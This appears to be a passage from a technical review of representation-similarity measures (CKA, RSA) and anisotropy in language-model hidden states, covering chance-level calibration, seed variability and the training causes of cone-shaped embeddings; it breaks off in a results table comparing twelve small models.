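$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{PR_X \, PR_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $PR_X$ and $PR_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two samples. To derive this, let $K$ and $L$ be the tables of dot products between centred vectors. Averaged over the shuffles, their diagonals contribute $\mathrm{tr}K\,\mathrm{tr}L/n$ to the numerator. The rows of a centred table sum to zero, so its off-diagonal entries add up to minus its trace, and they contribute another $\mathrm{tr}K\,\mathrm{tr}L/(n(n-1))$. The total is $\mathrm{tr}K\,\mathrm{tr}L/(n-1)$. Dividing by the norms of the tables gives the formula, because $PR_X = (\mathrm{tr}K)^2/\|K\|_F^2$.

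We can check this by comparing the centred square from the first section with relabelled copies of itself. Only three pairings differ in their geometry. One matches opposite corners with opposite corners, and the other two match opposite corners with neighbouring ones. CKA is 1 for the first pairing and 0.5 for each of the others, so it averages 2/3, which is what the formula gives for $n = 4$ and two effective dimensions. RSA is 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others, so it averages 0.

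Gröger and colleagues write in their main text that measures built on distances also have a chance level that rises with width, but they make an exception for RSA in the appendix. In simulations with unrelated data, the average RSA score stayed near zero at every width, as follows from the derivation in the previous section.

Nearest-neighbour overlap also has a chance level, but a much smaller one. This measure is the share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its $k$ nearest in the other, averaged over all items. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being shared, where $n$ is the number of items. Chance overlap is about 0.01 at any width with 1,024 items and $k = 10$, but rises to 0.25 with 21 items and $k = 5$.

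Width also inflates CKA when two representations really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, the measured value tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value is. In their example, if the true CKA is $c$, the measured value is roughly

$$\frac{c + d/n}{1 + d/n}.$$

A true value of 0.25 therefore comes out as 0.63 when there are as many coordinates as items, and as 0.92 when there are eight times as many coordinates as items.

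### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of many scores is larger than a typical one, and deeper models supply more scores to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that, if chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread of about $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most

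$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for two 12-layer models, which have 144 layer pairs. For a 26-layer and a 32-layer model, which have 832, it would average about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller.

RSA is as vulnerable to this as CKA. A mean chance score of zero doesn't help if researchers report only the highest score. In the earlier example, where 21 items differed in how far each was from all the others, chance scores had a standard deviation of 0.22. The highest of 832 independent scores of that kind would be about 0.65.

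### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling items between models, as in an ordinary permutation test, and then using the shuffled scores to set a new zero point:

1. Compute the score with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the items of one model and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold $\tau$ for a 5% test is the 191st from the bottom.
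4. If the real score is at or below $\tau$, set the calibrated score to 0. Otherwise, rescale it so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

Suppose two narrow models have a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while two wide models have a CKA of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.45. The wide pair has the higher CKA but the lower calibrated score, $0.17/0.55 = 0.31$ compared with $0.30/0.80 = 0.38$ for the narrow pair. If each pair's real score is higher than all 200 of its shuffled scores, both pairs have a p-value of $1/201$, or 0.005, so the difference can't be seen from the p-values alone.

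The approximation above for related representations justifies the rescaling in the last step. In that approximation, the average chance score is $m = (d/n)/(1 + d/n)$, and $(s-m)/(1-m)$ equals the true value $c$. Using the threshold instead of the average gives a somewhat lower result.

When a study reports the highest-scoring layer pair, the shuffle test has to repeat the search for that pair. Each shuffle applies the same new order to all layers of one model, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs, and keeps the maximum. The study then compares the real maximum with the shuffled ones. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the highest score doesn't correct for the search. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of random numbers, and the maximum still rose with depth when they calibrated each pair separately, but the calibrated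 score stayed level when they included the search in the shuffling.

The basic procedure's false positive rate stayed at or below 5% on unrelated data with 128 to 4,096 items and up to 2,048 coordinates, drawn from both normal and heavy-tailed distributions. The guarantee on that rate depends on the items being exchangeable, so if the items come in groups, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

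### Which claims of convergence survive

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike internally as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis behind it with 1,024 images and their captions. They compared 204 pairs, each with a language model from one of three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and a vision model from one of five, and scored each pair by its best-matching layers. They then correlated the scores, before and after calibration, with how capable the language model was.

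| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap ($k = 10$) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of vectors fits the other after the best rotation. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in overall geometry mostly comes from width and depth, while agreement about which items are neighbours is real and grows with capability. But a correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend, so the stronger evidence against overall convergence comes from debiased CKA, where no trend remains. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The text and image models therefore share some overall geometry, but there is little evidence that better language models share more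 of it.

Agreement about neighbours doesn't extend to exact distances. A version of CKA that responds only to very close items showed almost no alignment after calibration. RSA falls between measures of neighbours and measures of exact distance, since it ignores exact distances but compares the distance ranks of all pairs, near and far. The table of trends has no entry for RSA, so these results don't settle whether convergence measured by RSA would remain after calibration. They also compare language models with vision models, and two language models trained on much the same text could well share more.

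### Debiased CKA

Another option is debiased CKA, which corrects for the width effect directly. Most of the chance agreement in CKA comes from the diagonals of the two dot-product tables, which hold each item's product with itself. These entries are never negative, and they are large for every item when the vectors are wide. In the mismatched squares above, the diagonals produce the entire score of 0.5. Debiased CKA leaves them out and makes some smaller adjustments, so unrelated data score about zero on average, and some scores are slightly negative.

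Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, from 0.07 to 0.71 by the approximation they cite, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. For random tables like these, ordinary CKA can approach 1 only if both tables have many more columns than rows.

They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the pictures, which destroys any real correspondence, hardly changed ordinary CKA but reduced debiased CKA to zero. With the pictures in the right order, debiased CKA showed a small alignment with brain scans and none with magnetic recordings. Ordinary CKA, however, had suggested that both kinds of data matched the networks better in later layers.

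Later work has used debiased CKA mainly as a check. Gröger and colleagues found that it closely matches their calibrated CKA for a single pair of representations. Debiased CKA doesn't correct for a search over layers, which may be why it still showed a trend of 0.65 before calibration in the table above.

Debiasing also can't stop a few high-variance directions from dominating the score. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) removed the leading principal component from a representation, and its CKA with the original fell to 0.27. Debiased CKA gave a similar pattern. The remaining geometry still had consistent structure. When Raju split the coordinates at random into halves and built an RDM from each half, the two RDMs correlated at 0.95.

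The split-half correlation depends on the choice of axes. Raju rotated another representation to align its axes with its principal components, which leaves every distance unchanged. The split-half correlation fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the original and rotated versions stayed at 1. Split-half correlation therefore measures how a representation's geometry is spread across its coordinates, and it can't replace a comparison between models.

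### Features that dominate the distances

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether dominant directions always carry the most important computations, in which case their dominance would matter less. They trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both counted equally in the training objective.

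The easy feature nevertheless accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the first two principal components, the items formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When the researchers kept just those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference in variance but didn't eliminate it. Some combinations of training settings weakened or reversed the bias toward the easy feature, but it also appeared in small transformers.

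The researchers also checked that the network used both features. Pushing the hidden state along the direction for one feature changed the network's answer about that feature but not about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two values were closer together.

RSA gave misleading results on these networks, in the way one would expect from the variances. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared all the networks with each other. Two networks that both computed hard odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The main analysis used Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation, and cosine distance gave similar results.

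A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a network stores two independent yes-or-no features in perpendicular directions, with the values of the easy feature a distance $a$ apart and those of the hard feature $b$ apart. The squared distance between two items is then

$$D_{ij} = a^2 e_{ij} + b^2 h_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the items differ in the easy feature and 0 otherwise, and $h_{ij}$ does the same for the hard one. Take a second network that has the same easy feature but a different hard one. If each feature splits a large set of items in half, the Pearson correlation between the two RDMs is $a^4/(a^4+b^4)$. If the networks share only the hard feature, it is $b^4/(a^4+b^4)$. With $a = 3b$, the easy feature has 90% of the variance and the correlations are 0.99 and 0.01.

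Spearman's rho reduces the bias by ranking the distances. The squared distances take four equally common values, so their ranks are evenly spaced however much larger $a$ is than $b$. The correlations become 0.8 for a network that shares only the easy feature and 0.2 for one that shares only the hard feature, so the first still scores four times as high.

Researchers can test whether a few strong directions are behind an RSA score by removing the leading principal components and recomputing the score. Parra did this with 25 GPT-2-small models, trained on five kinds of text with five random seeds each. The RSA scores compare the models with brain recordings, not with one another. For models trained on children's stories, the score fell from 0.075 to 0.042 when Parra removed three components. For models trained on code, it fell from 0.047–0.049 to 0.023–0.030. The leading components therefore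 accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of each score, but the story models still scored higher. Centring had a similar effect on the story models, whose peak score was about 0.14 before it.

### How much random seeds matter

Parra's experiment also shows how much two models can differ when they share an architecture and a type of training text. The seed sets the random initial weights and affects which documents a model trains on. For one of the five seeds, the data was also prepared slightly differently. Parra compared the models on 243 English sentences with ordinary linear CKA, averaged over the last eight of the 12 layers.

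The formula for shuffled data gives the chance level of these scores. The table below uses this formula with the highest effective dimension at any layer, so the chance level is an upper estimate. The last column subtracts this level from each score and rescales the result so that a perfect match stays at 1.

| Training text | CKA between seeds | Highest effective dimension | Chance level, at most | Corrected CKA |
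|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.90 | 26 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Python | 0.71 | 41 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 19 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 | 83 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The assembly models agree barely more than untrained networks before the correction, but clearly more after it. The untrained networks vary in many more directions, which raises their chance level. Using their last layer instead would raise their corrected score only to 0.56.

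Even 0.50 is a lot of agreement for untrained networks, probably because many of the inputs shared long stretches of text. The sentences come from 24 topics, and each model read a sentence together with the earlier sentences on its topic. Any network that roughly preserves this overlap will group the sentences by topic. The chance level doesn't account for this grouping, because it comes from shuffling the sentences freely, which breaks up the topics.

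Agreement between seeds can also be high even if the models haven't learned a rich geometry. It is almost as high for the machine-code models as for the story models, but the machine-code models have so few effective dimensions that their representations can differ little between seeds.

The training text still made a larger difference than the seed. Average CKA was higher between models trained on the same text than between models trained on different texts, by only 0.06 at the first layer but by over 0.3 from the fifth layer on. The C and assembly texts contained the same functions, and models trained on them had a CKA of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for C and Python and 0.23 for Python and machine code. The seed scores provide a noise floor for these comparisons. A CKA of 0.7 between two unrelated releases would be no lower than what Parra found between two Python models trained with the same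 recipe.

### Same distances, different organisation

Two networks can have similar distances between items even when their individual units play different roles. To create such a case, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both groups recognised about 98.5% of digits.

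Over 20 seeds, RSA similarity was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.961 between ordinary and specialised networks. CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. A measure of how the units' response patterns relate to one another fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks had more separate pathways for different digits and did slightly worse on heavily blurred images (28% correct against 32%).

RSA is designed to ignore how a network assigns information to units, so it worked as intended here, but the result limits what can be concluded from a high score. Bertram and colleagues say that RSA and CKA are informative about what someone could read out of a set of units, and recommend also measuring how those units are organised. This matters for anyone who wants to apply a finding about particular units in one model to another.

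Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic. They accept that raw RSA can differ widely between networks that do the same thing, and trace much of the problem to redundant features. In the network with an easy and a hard feature and $a = 3b$, suppose a single unit carries the hard feature. Replacing that unit with nine identical copies and dividing each copy's outgoing weight by nine leaves the network's output unchanged, but makes the hard feature contribute nine times as much to squared distances. The Pearson correlation between the old and new RDMs is only 0.78, and Spearman's rho is 0.95.

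Yamins and Nayebi prove that a table of similarities between items splits into a core part, which reflects the task, and a part that comes from redundancy. Removing the second part leaves a geometry that two minimal networks should share if they solve the same hard task. They do not test whether this correction reduces the disagreements between measures in practice.

The digit experiment doesn't contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theory. Recognising digits is an easy task with many possible solutions, and the extra objective steered some networks towards a particular one. Predicting text is much harder, and they argue that language models probably use a substantial share of the units in each layer. For transformers, their theory predicts matching units inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. In the residual stream, where RSA studies usually take their hidden states, it predicts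 a match only up to a linear map. These predictions assume minimal networks, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest testing that assumption by pruning units or narrowing layers until performance drops.

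## Anisotropy from layer to layer in released models

In 2019, Ethayarajh measured anisotropy across the layers of GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. In GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity stayed near 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in BERT and ELMo too, although BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy was inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

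Ethayarajh corrected for the cone by subtracting each layer's anisotropy, $A$, from the other similarities at that layer. If $S$ is the average cosine between one word's vectors in different sentences, the corrected score is $S - A$. By this score, GPT-2's last layer looked almost entirely specific to context. The subtraction contributes to that result because $S$ can't exceed 1, so the corrected score can't exceed $1 - A$, which is close to zero in that layer regardless of how context affects the vectors.

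Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, remove this ceiling by dividing by it:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - A}{1 - A}.$$

With $A = 0.99$ and $s = 0.995$, subtraction gives 0.005 and this formula gives 0.5. Under the earlier model of a shared mean plus variation, the formula gives on average $\varepsilon_i \cdot \varepsilon_j / \sigma^2$, which is the cosine between the centred vectors if their lengths are similar. Rescaling therefore has roughly the same effect as centring.

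### Profiles in newer models

Anisotropy does not always rise steadily towards the output. Holmström and colleagues plotted the mean cosine by layer for 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, it rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply over the last two. The middle-layer values exceed 0.85 in all 21 models and reach 0.99 in OPT and Qwen3. BLOOM-560M has the lowest maximum, 0.86. The XGLM family varies most, and XGLM-4.5B dips to 0.57 partway through.

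Studies that sample other kinds of vectors report very different levels of anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* averages over all tokens in a program. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) uses the state of each prompt's last token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, examined Mamba-130M, which replaces attention with a recurrent state, a summary that the model updates at every token.

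| Model | Vectors compared | Mean cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Single words | 0.6 in layers 2–8, almost 1 in the last | Ethayarajh |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Single tokens, ten languages | 0.95 at one middle layer | Holmström and colleagues |
| StarEncoder | Program averages | 0.94–0.98 across layers | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Program averages | 0.84–0.95 across layers | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* |
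| CodeLlama-7B | Program averages | 0.74–0.97 across layers | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* |
| Llama, Mistral | Last token of each prompt | About 0.2, nearly flat | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* |
| Pythia | Last token of each prompt | About 0.8, nearly flat | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* |
| Mamba-130M | Final recurrent state | 0.9999 | Wagh and Singh |

The anisotropy gap between Llama and CodeLlama, which Meta built from a Llama model, is smaller than it looks, and pooling could account for much of it. By the shared-mean formula, averaging 50 independent tokens would raise an anisotropy of 0.2 to 0.93, though the real increase is smaller.

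The choice of pairs can also change the shape of a profile. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* compared different prompts and found that the cosine changed little with depth in Llama, excluding the last layer. It notes that Viswanathan and colleagues saw the cosine rise across Llama's layers, but they compared tokens within one prompt, which become more alike as they take in the same context.

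The Mamba figure needs the most care because it measures the recurrent state, which is separate from the residual stream. When Wagh and Singh instead averaged the model's token outputs, ten sentences on unrelated topics had a mean cosine of 0.453. The same averaging gave 0.9966 on 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark. Neither value is a good baseline, because ten sentences provide only 45 pairs, whose cosines had a standard deviation of 0.33, and the two sentences in a benchmark pair are often related.

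Wagh and Singh also conclude that the recurrent state is nearly constant across sentences, because a classifier trained on it to judge grammaticality gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. But a classifier trained on the same state was 79.0% accurate at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, where guessing would give about 50%. At a mean cosine of 0.9999, the states still vary by about 1% of the length of their mean, and this variation evidently carries usable information.

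Some transformers may not be anisotropic at their output. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and attribute this to the normalisation step after the last layer. This is compatible with a mean cosine of 0.8 in Pythia's earlier layers, since the two results describe different places in the network.

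### Measures based on variance

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, report a bell-shaped profile for decoders, the models that predict text from left to right. Anisotropy is highest in the middle layers of all the decoders they examined, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. In encoders such as BERT, which read a sentence in both directions, it is more even. For GPT-2 this seems to contradict Ethayarajh's rise towards the output, but the two studies measured different things. Razzhigaev and colleagues centre the states of a layer and compute the share of variance along the leading direction,

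$$p_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions.

Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, report both the mean cosine and the concentration of variance for the same models. In GPT-2, ten directions carry up to 97% of the variance, and the first dominates most strongly in layers 3 to 8, where the mean cosine is only moderate. So GPT-2's variation is most concentrated in one direction in the middle of the network, while its offset from the origin is largest relative to the variation at the end.

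ELECTRA, an encoder that Bihani and Rayz also tested, shows the opposite mismatch. Its vectors form tight clusters in separate regions, so pairs from different clusters have low cosines and lower the mean. ELECTRA therefore looks fairly isotropic by mean cosine, even though its vectors leave most directions empty.

In *IsoScore* (2022), Rudman and colleagues proposed a measure of how evenly a set of vectors uses the available directions. A score of 1 means equal variance in every direction, and 0 means that all the variance lies along one, so the scale runs opposite to anisotropy. The calculation starts with the $d$ variances along the principal directions, rescaled so that the list has length $\sqrt{d}$. It then measures the squared distance of this list from a list of ones. Expanding the square gives

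$$\|\hat{\lambda} - \mathbf{1}\|^2 = 2d - 2\sqrt{d \cdot PR},$$

where $PR$ is the participation ratio. After the remaining rescaling steps, everything else cancels:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{PR - 1}{d - 1}.$$

IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It can't detect a shared offset, since it uses only variances. The four corners of the square in the first worked example have an IsoScore of 0.5 before and after centring.

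Razzhigaev's measure, the share of variance $p_1$ in the leading direction, is closely tied to the participation ratio, which always lies between $1/p_1$ and $1/p_1^2$. A leading direction with 90% of the variance therefore implies an effective dimension between 1.1 and 1.2. The main disagreement is between the mean cosine and the variance-based measures. For a study that uses uncentred cosines, a high mean cosine is the relevant warning sign. Centring the vectors first removes the offset, and the participation ratio or IsoScore is then more informative about the remaining variation.

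### Outlier coordinates and outlier tokens

A single coordinate can produce a high mean cosine. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, cite two studies which found that nearly all of BERT's vectors have large values in the same two coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, developed a test for such cases. The cosine between $x$ and $y$ is a sum over coordinates, so the contribution of coordinate $k$ to the anisotropy is

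$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_k\, y_k}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right].$$

Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates often accounted for most of the cosine similarity between vectors in GPT-2, BERT and similar models. These coordinates were not the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour. They then standardised the vectors, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate could dominate. The resulting similarities agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

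An artificial example shows the effect of each half of that operation separately. Each vector has 100 independent coordinates. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other 99 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Quantity | Original | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | About 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of variance in the outlier coordinate | 50% | 50% | 1% |
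| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 3.9 | 100 |
| IsoScore | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

Centring alone removes the anisotropy, but the outlier still accounts for half of the variance, so it strongly affects which centred vectors count as similar. A mean cosine near zero after centring therefore doesn't rule out an outlier coordinate. Standardising removes the outlier's influence too, but it gives noisy coordinates as much weight as informative ones. It also depends on the axes, and would do little to reduce a dominant direction spread over hundreds of coordinates.

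*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) describes a related effect in a few tokens, often including the first in the text. In a handful of coordinates, these tokens have values up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones. These large values appear after the first few layers, hardly depend on the input and shrink near the output.

A few such tokens can distort variance-based measures while leaving the mean cosine almost unchanged. If 1% of tokens are shifted away from the rest in the same direction, by 100 times the typical spread, that direction accounts for 99% of the variance and IsoScore falls almost to 0. But only 2% of random pairs include one of these tokens, so the mean cosine can change by at most about 0.04.

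This may partly explain the bell-shaped profiles and why two components cover 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B. One component might have been enough, since the software that Holmström and colleagues used never keeps fewer than two. Their classifier results are consistent with this explanation. At the layers where two components held most of the variance, a classifier limited to those components did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a token came from. Another classifier, which used all the remaining directions, was right 96% to 99% of the time.

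### Where the shared direction comes from

If all states are scaled to unit length, the anisotropy of a large sample is the squared length of their average, so a high mean cosine always implies a shared direction. A shared mean vector is therefore closer to a restatement of anisotropy than a cause of it, though many papers list it among the causes. The code models fit this relation closely. CodeLlama's mean-norm ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across layers, which gives 0.72 to 0.98 when squared, and its measured cosines range from 0.74 to 0.97.

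Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the role of a shared mean by correlating each layer's mean cosine with the length of its average state. They found no significant correlation in GPT-2 or in the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base. Those models could still have a shared direction, because the length of the average state also grows when all states get longer, as they do in GPT-2, and such growth doesn't affect the cosine.

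Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, split the average squared length of the states into three parts: the squared length of the overall mean, the variance between different tokens, and the variance among uses of the same token. They applied this to about 12 million states from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. In deeper layers, the overall mean moved farther from the origin, and more of the variance came from context and less from the identity of the token. The share of average squared length due to a word's own mean varies widely between words. In BERT's sixth layer, "once" and "winked" have nearly equal average squared lengths, but this share is 49% for "once" and 83% for "winked". By the shared-mean formula, these shares are roughly the average cosines between two uses of each word.

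#### Token frequency and the Adam optimiser

The question is then why training produces a shared direction. One explanation starts with the output embeddings. Let $h$ be the last hidden state, $w_i$ the output vector for token $i$, $p_i$ the probability the model gives that token, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the token is correct and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the training loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\, h.$$

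A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so nearly every training step pushes its vector slightly away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states share a common component, the vectors of thousands of rare tokens drift in the same direction.

Under plain gradient descent, updates to the other tokens' vectors compensate. The probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one $y_i$ equals 1, so the gradients sum to zero and the average output vector can't move. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks this balance by dividing each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so their updates grow relative to those of common tokens and the average vector shifts. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) makes this argument and tests it by giving every token in the vocabulary the same divisor, which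 restores the balance. The embeddings became more isotropic, and the models performed better when the training dataset was large enough.

This is the most direct evidence on causes, because the researchers changed one part of training and the geometry changed. But it concerns embeddings, and the strongest cones are in the middle layers. Holmström and colleagues propose using optimisers of this kind to test whether anisotropy causes the patterns they found in hidden states. Anisotropy in embedding tables also varies widely between models. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input embeddings of six models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next highest.

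In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked input embeddings through the later checkpoints of two SmolLM2 models and of Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The embeddings of more frequent tokens tended to stay closer to their own average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, an encoder trained on a more balanced mix of languages, the correlation was −0.2 at 210 million parameters and 0.1 at 610 million. These results show that frequency affects how much an embedding moves, but not that frequency creates the cone.

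Rare tokens can't fully explain anisotropy. Godey and colleagues measured models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their vocabulary. All had substantial anisotropy in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have more than the others. Speech transformers had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Vision transformers varied, and one was close to isotropic. Most image networks built on convolutions instead of attention were isotropic.

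#### Self-attention

Godey and colleagues attribute the remaining anisotropy to self-attention, in which each token has a query vector and a key vector. A softmax turns the dot products between one token's query and all the keys into weights for combining information. The researchers added the same vector to random inputs, then passed them through an untrained block of BERT's design. The outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs for every size of the added vector. As that vector grew, attention concentrated more weight on a few tokens.

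Godey and colleagues then followed a BERT model through training. The average query and average key moved in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last layers, while attention sharpened in all layers. They infer that training favours sharp attention, that sharp attention needs large dot products, and that shared offsets are an easy way to produce them.

The algebra supports only part of this. Write each query as $\bar{q} + \delta q_i$ and each key as $\bar{k} + \delta k_j$. The dot product is

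$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar{q}\cdot\bar{k} + \delta q_i \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q}\cdot\delta k_j + \delta q_i\cdot\delta k_j.$$

The softmax compares keys for a fixed query, so any term that is the same for all keys cancels, which removes the first two terms. The product of the averages can therefore be very large without sharpening attention. The third term can sharpen it, because a large average query makes every token attend to the same few keys. An offset in the queries is useful for this, but an offset in the keys has no direct effect on attention.

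The large Pythia models are also evidence against the strong version of the claim, since they use self-attention and their outputs are still isotropic. Attention probably makes a cone likely in many layers without guaranteeing one in every layer.

### The last layer of small models

One proposed cause is specific to small models. In *Why Do Small Language Models Underperform?* (2024), Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot studied saturation, in which a small model's performance drops late in training and then plateaus. They found saturation in the smaller Pythia models, alongside a rise in last-layer anisotropy.

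Their explanation is a limit on the output step, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck. Collect the last hidden states for $N$ contexts in a matrix $H$ with $d$ columns, and the output vectors for $V$ tokens in a matrix $W$. The scores for every token in every context are

$$HW^\top, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(HW^\top) \le d.$$

Pythia-70M has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of about 50,000. Its table of scores can vary in at most 512 independent ways, however good its earlier layers are, and the next-token probabilities of real text seem to need more. Godey and colleagues estimate that this limit starts to hurt performance below a width of about 1,000. Narrower models tended to end training with degenerate last-layer states, and the singular values of their output matrices became very uneven.

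Later measurements fit this account only in part. Machina and Mercer report isotropic outputs in the large Pythia models, where the bottleneck should matter least. GPT-2, with a width of 768, has its strongest cone in the last layer. But OPT-125M has the same width, and Holmström and colleagues find that the mean cosine in its family drops in the last two layers. The weakest cone they measure is in BLOOM-560M, whose width of 1,024 is close to the proposed limit. Qwen3-0.6B also has that width, and the mean cosine in its family drops at the end of the network too, even though the family was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia.

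Anisotropy can drop from 0.99 and still be high, and a profile of the finished model can't show whether the last layer deteriorated during training. Still, a narrow model is not always most anisotropic at the output. The families also differ in data, vocabulary and training length, so testing for an effect of size requires models that share all three.

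## Twelve small models measured with one protocol

The studies in the previous section used different texts, token positions and kinds of average, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the models or the methods. Jeong avoided much of this problem by running one procedure on twelve models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of six releases with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The releases differ in size, developer, training data and architecture, so a pattern across them can only suggest a cause.

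### The procedure

Jeong compared how the models arrange 20 emotion concepts, such as "afraid", "guilty" and "proud", plus "neutral". The inputs were short third-person prose passages describing each emotion. All models ran in 16-bit half precision. Jeong averaged the final-token states for each of the 21 concepts, centred the averages, and built the RDM at the layer where their mean cosine was lowest. Jeong calls this the best layer, though it may not be the one that best separates the emotions.

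Jeong measures anisotropy on different inputs, the twenty neutral sentences described in the first section, without centring. These sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday.", all end in a full stop, so if Jeong also used the final token here, all twenty states are for the same token. That would give a higher anisotropy than a random sample of words.

Jeong used two software libraries because TransformerLens did not support SmolLM2 or the Mistral release. A check on Llama 3.2 3B showed that the choice of library hardly matters. The two libraries' emotion vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999998, and their RDMs correlated with a rho of 0.99999.

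The table gives the results for each release, with the base version first and the tuned version second. The last column is the RSA score between the two versions.

| Release | Parameters | Best layer (depth) | Anisotropy | RDM spread | Base–tuned rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 1.0B | 9 (35%), 15 (58%) | 0.997, 0.982 | 0.333, 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 15, 15 (54%) | 0.830, 0.848 | 0.127, 0.130 | 0.975 |
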